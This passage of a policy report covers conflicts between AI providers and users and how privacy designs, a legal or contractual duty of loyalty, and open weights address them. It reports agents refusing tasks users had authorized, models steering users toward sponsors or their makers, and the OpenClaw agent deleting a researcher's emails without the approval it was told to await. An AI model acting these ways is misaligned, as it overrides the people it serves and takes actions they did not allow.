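Hiding data doesn't remove refusals that the developer trained into the model, but it does change what the provider learns about a request, and therefore whether the provider can suspend the user's account. Sending less data can also cause unnecessary refusals. For example, a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose might get an answer only if the prompt includes her profession.

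### Four conflicts and four kinds of design

The table assumes that each design works as intended. Encrypted computation is still too slow for most of these tasks.

| Conflict | Work on the user's device | Private inference | Encrypted computation | Sending less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer competes with the provider | Protects whatever stays on the device; a request for help can still reveal the idea | Keeps drafts out of the provider's training data | Same protection, without relying on a chip | Weak, because the customer needs help with the secret itself |
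| The provider earns from ads or sales | A local model can compare offers, but may have biases of its own | Keeps the provider from building an ad profile; the model can still steer | Same as private inference | Makes it harder to tailor offers to the user's income; sponsored advice remains |
| The user is in a dispute with the provider | Keeps the draft private; the user can choose another company's model | Hides the draft; the advice may still favor the maker | Same as private inference | Weak, because the provider knows the facts of its own dispute |
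| The provider forbids the request | Refusals remain until the user changes the model; a fully local model has no account to suspend | Refusals remain; the provider learns of the request only if a misuse detector reports it | Refusals remain; the provider can't read the request | Refusals remain, and missing context may cause more of them |

In all four conflicts, the provider can still raise its prices or withdraw access unless the model runs entirely on hardware that the user controls.

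### A legal duty of loyalty

The law already requires many people who act for others to be loyal to them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the common-law duty of human agents to act "loyally for the principal's benefit", where the principal is the person the agent represents. Lawyers and trustees have similar duties, called fiduciary duties.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent can help its user and still be disloyal. For example, a user might be willing to pay $100 for a pair of headphones, and the agent might buy them for $90 from a shop that pays the agent's provider a commission, even though another shop sells them for $80. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) goes further and considers a conflict of interest a breach of loyalty even if it causes no harm. Correcting the agent's answers would therefore not be enough, because the provider would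 make its next decision under the same conflict. The paper proposes insulating the decisions that affect users from commercial pressure.

AI chatbots currently owe their users no such duty, as *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, explain why existing law probably won't create one by itself. The law treats software as a tool of the person using it, so the software can't be her agent in the legal sense. The company behind it isn't her agent either, because she doesn't directly control what it does. They therefore want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with fields such as healthcare and finance. These companies would have to:

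- disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent's decisions
- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests
- use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to another use
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions

Private inference could help enforce the rule on data use. Enforcing the ban on steering would require tests like those by Wu and colleagues and Catal and colleagues. Attestation could make such tests more useful by confirming that the patient's server runs the model the researchers tested. It would also have to cover the system prompt, which could contain a sponsor's instructions.

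Enforcement would be difficult. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users rarely see when an agent has steered them, and that each person's loss is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. Their example is Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which recommends products based on a user's shopping history. Users don't learn how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner proposed a law that would require providers of agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and forbid agents to benefit their providers at users' expense. The bill is still a discussion draft.

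Companies could also accept a duty of loyalty by contract. Loyal Agents, a project of Stanford University and the nonprofit Consumer Reports, is working on this as part of its aim to make agents "loyal by design", according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* states that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI sent people to one of the project's workshops.

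Attending a workshop doesn't commit a company to anything. Greenwood, whose report was commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents project, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. Even Consumer Reports' user agreement rules out a fiduciary relationship. Greenwood thinks providers are right to fear unlimited liability, but he notes that many companies selling software to law firms accept limited duties of this kind because the firms can't use the software otherwise. The developer of the patient's app could accept such duties too, even if the model's provider refused.

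Greenwood also wrote a sample contract and tested whether an agent based on GPT-4o mini would follow it. A judge model approved its behavior in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios. In some of the failures, the agent refused tasks that the user had authorized. The test provides little evidence about conflicts of interest, because only two consumer scenarios included a conflict that the software could score. The agent passed both, but an agent that failed half of such scenarios would still pass both a quarter of the time.

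### Models the user can replace

If the patient's agent runs an open-weight model on her own computer, the developer can't change the model, raise its price or cut off her access. A sponsor's instructions can get into the system prompt only through the agent's software. She can also switch to another model if she stops trusting this one. However, local models are still weaker than hosted ones at agent tasks.

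Public weights don't guarantee a neutral model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, yet Finke and Casper found that its models, among others, favor their maker. The open models in Maier and colleagues' test followed sponsors' instructions about half the time, so a company that hosts such a model could use it to steer customers. But open weights let anyone examine the model for bias, retrain it and share the result.

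A user could also have a model from a different company check important recommendations. The check might reveal that the first agent had ignored a cheaper clinic. With ordinary cloud models, however, a second provider would receive her letter. Running both models in attested hardware would avoid that, as would giving the second model only the list of clinics and prices.

An agent that is free of a provider's interests can still be careless. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, came without safety or security guardrails, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. In February 2026, an AI security researcher at Meta told it to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox without her approval.
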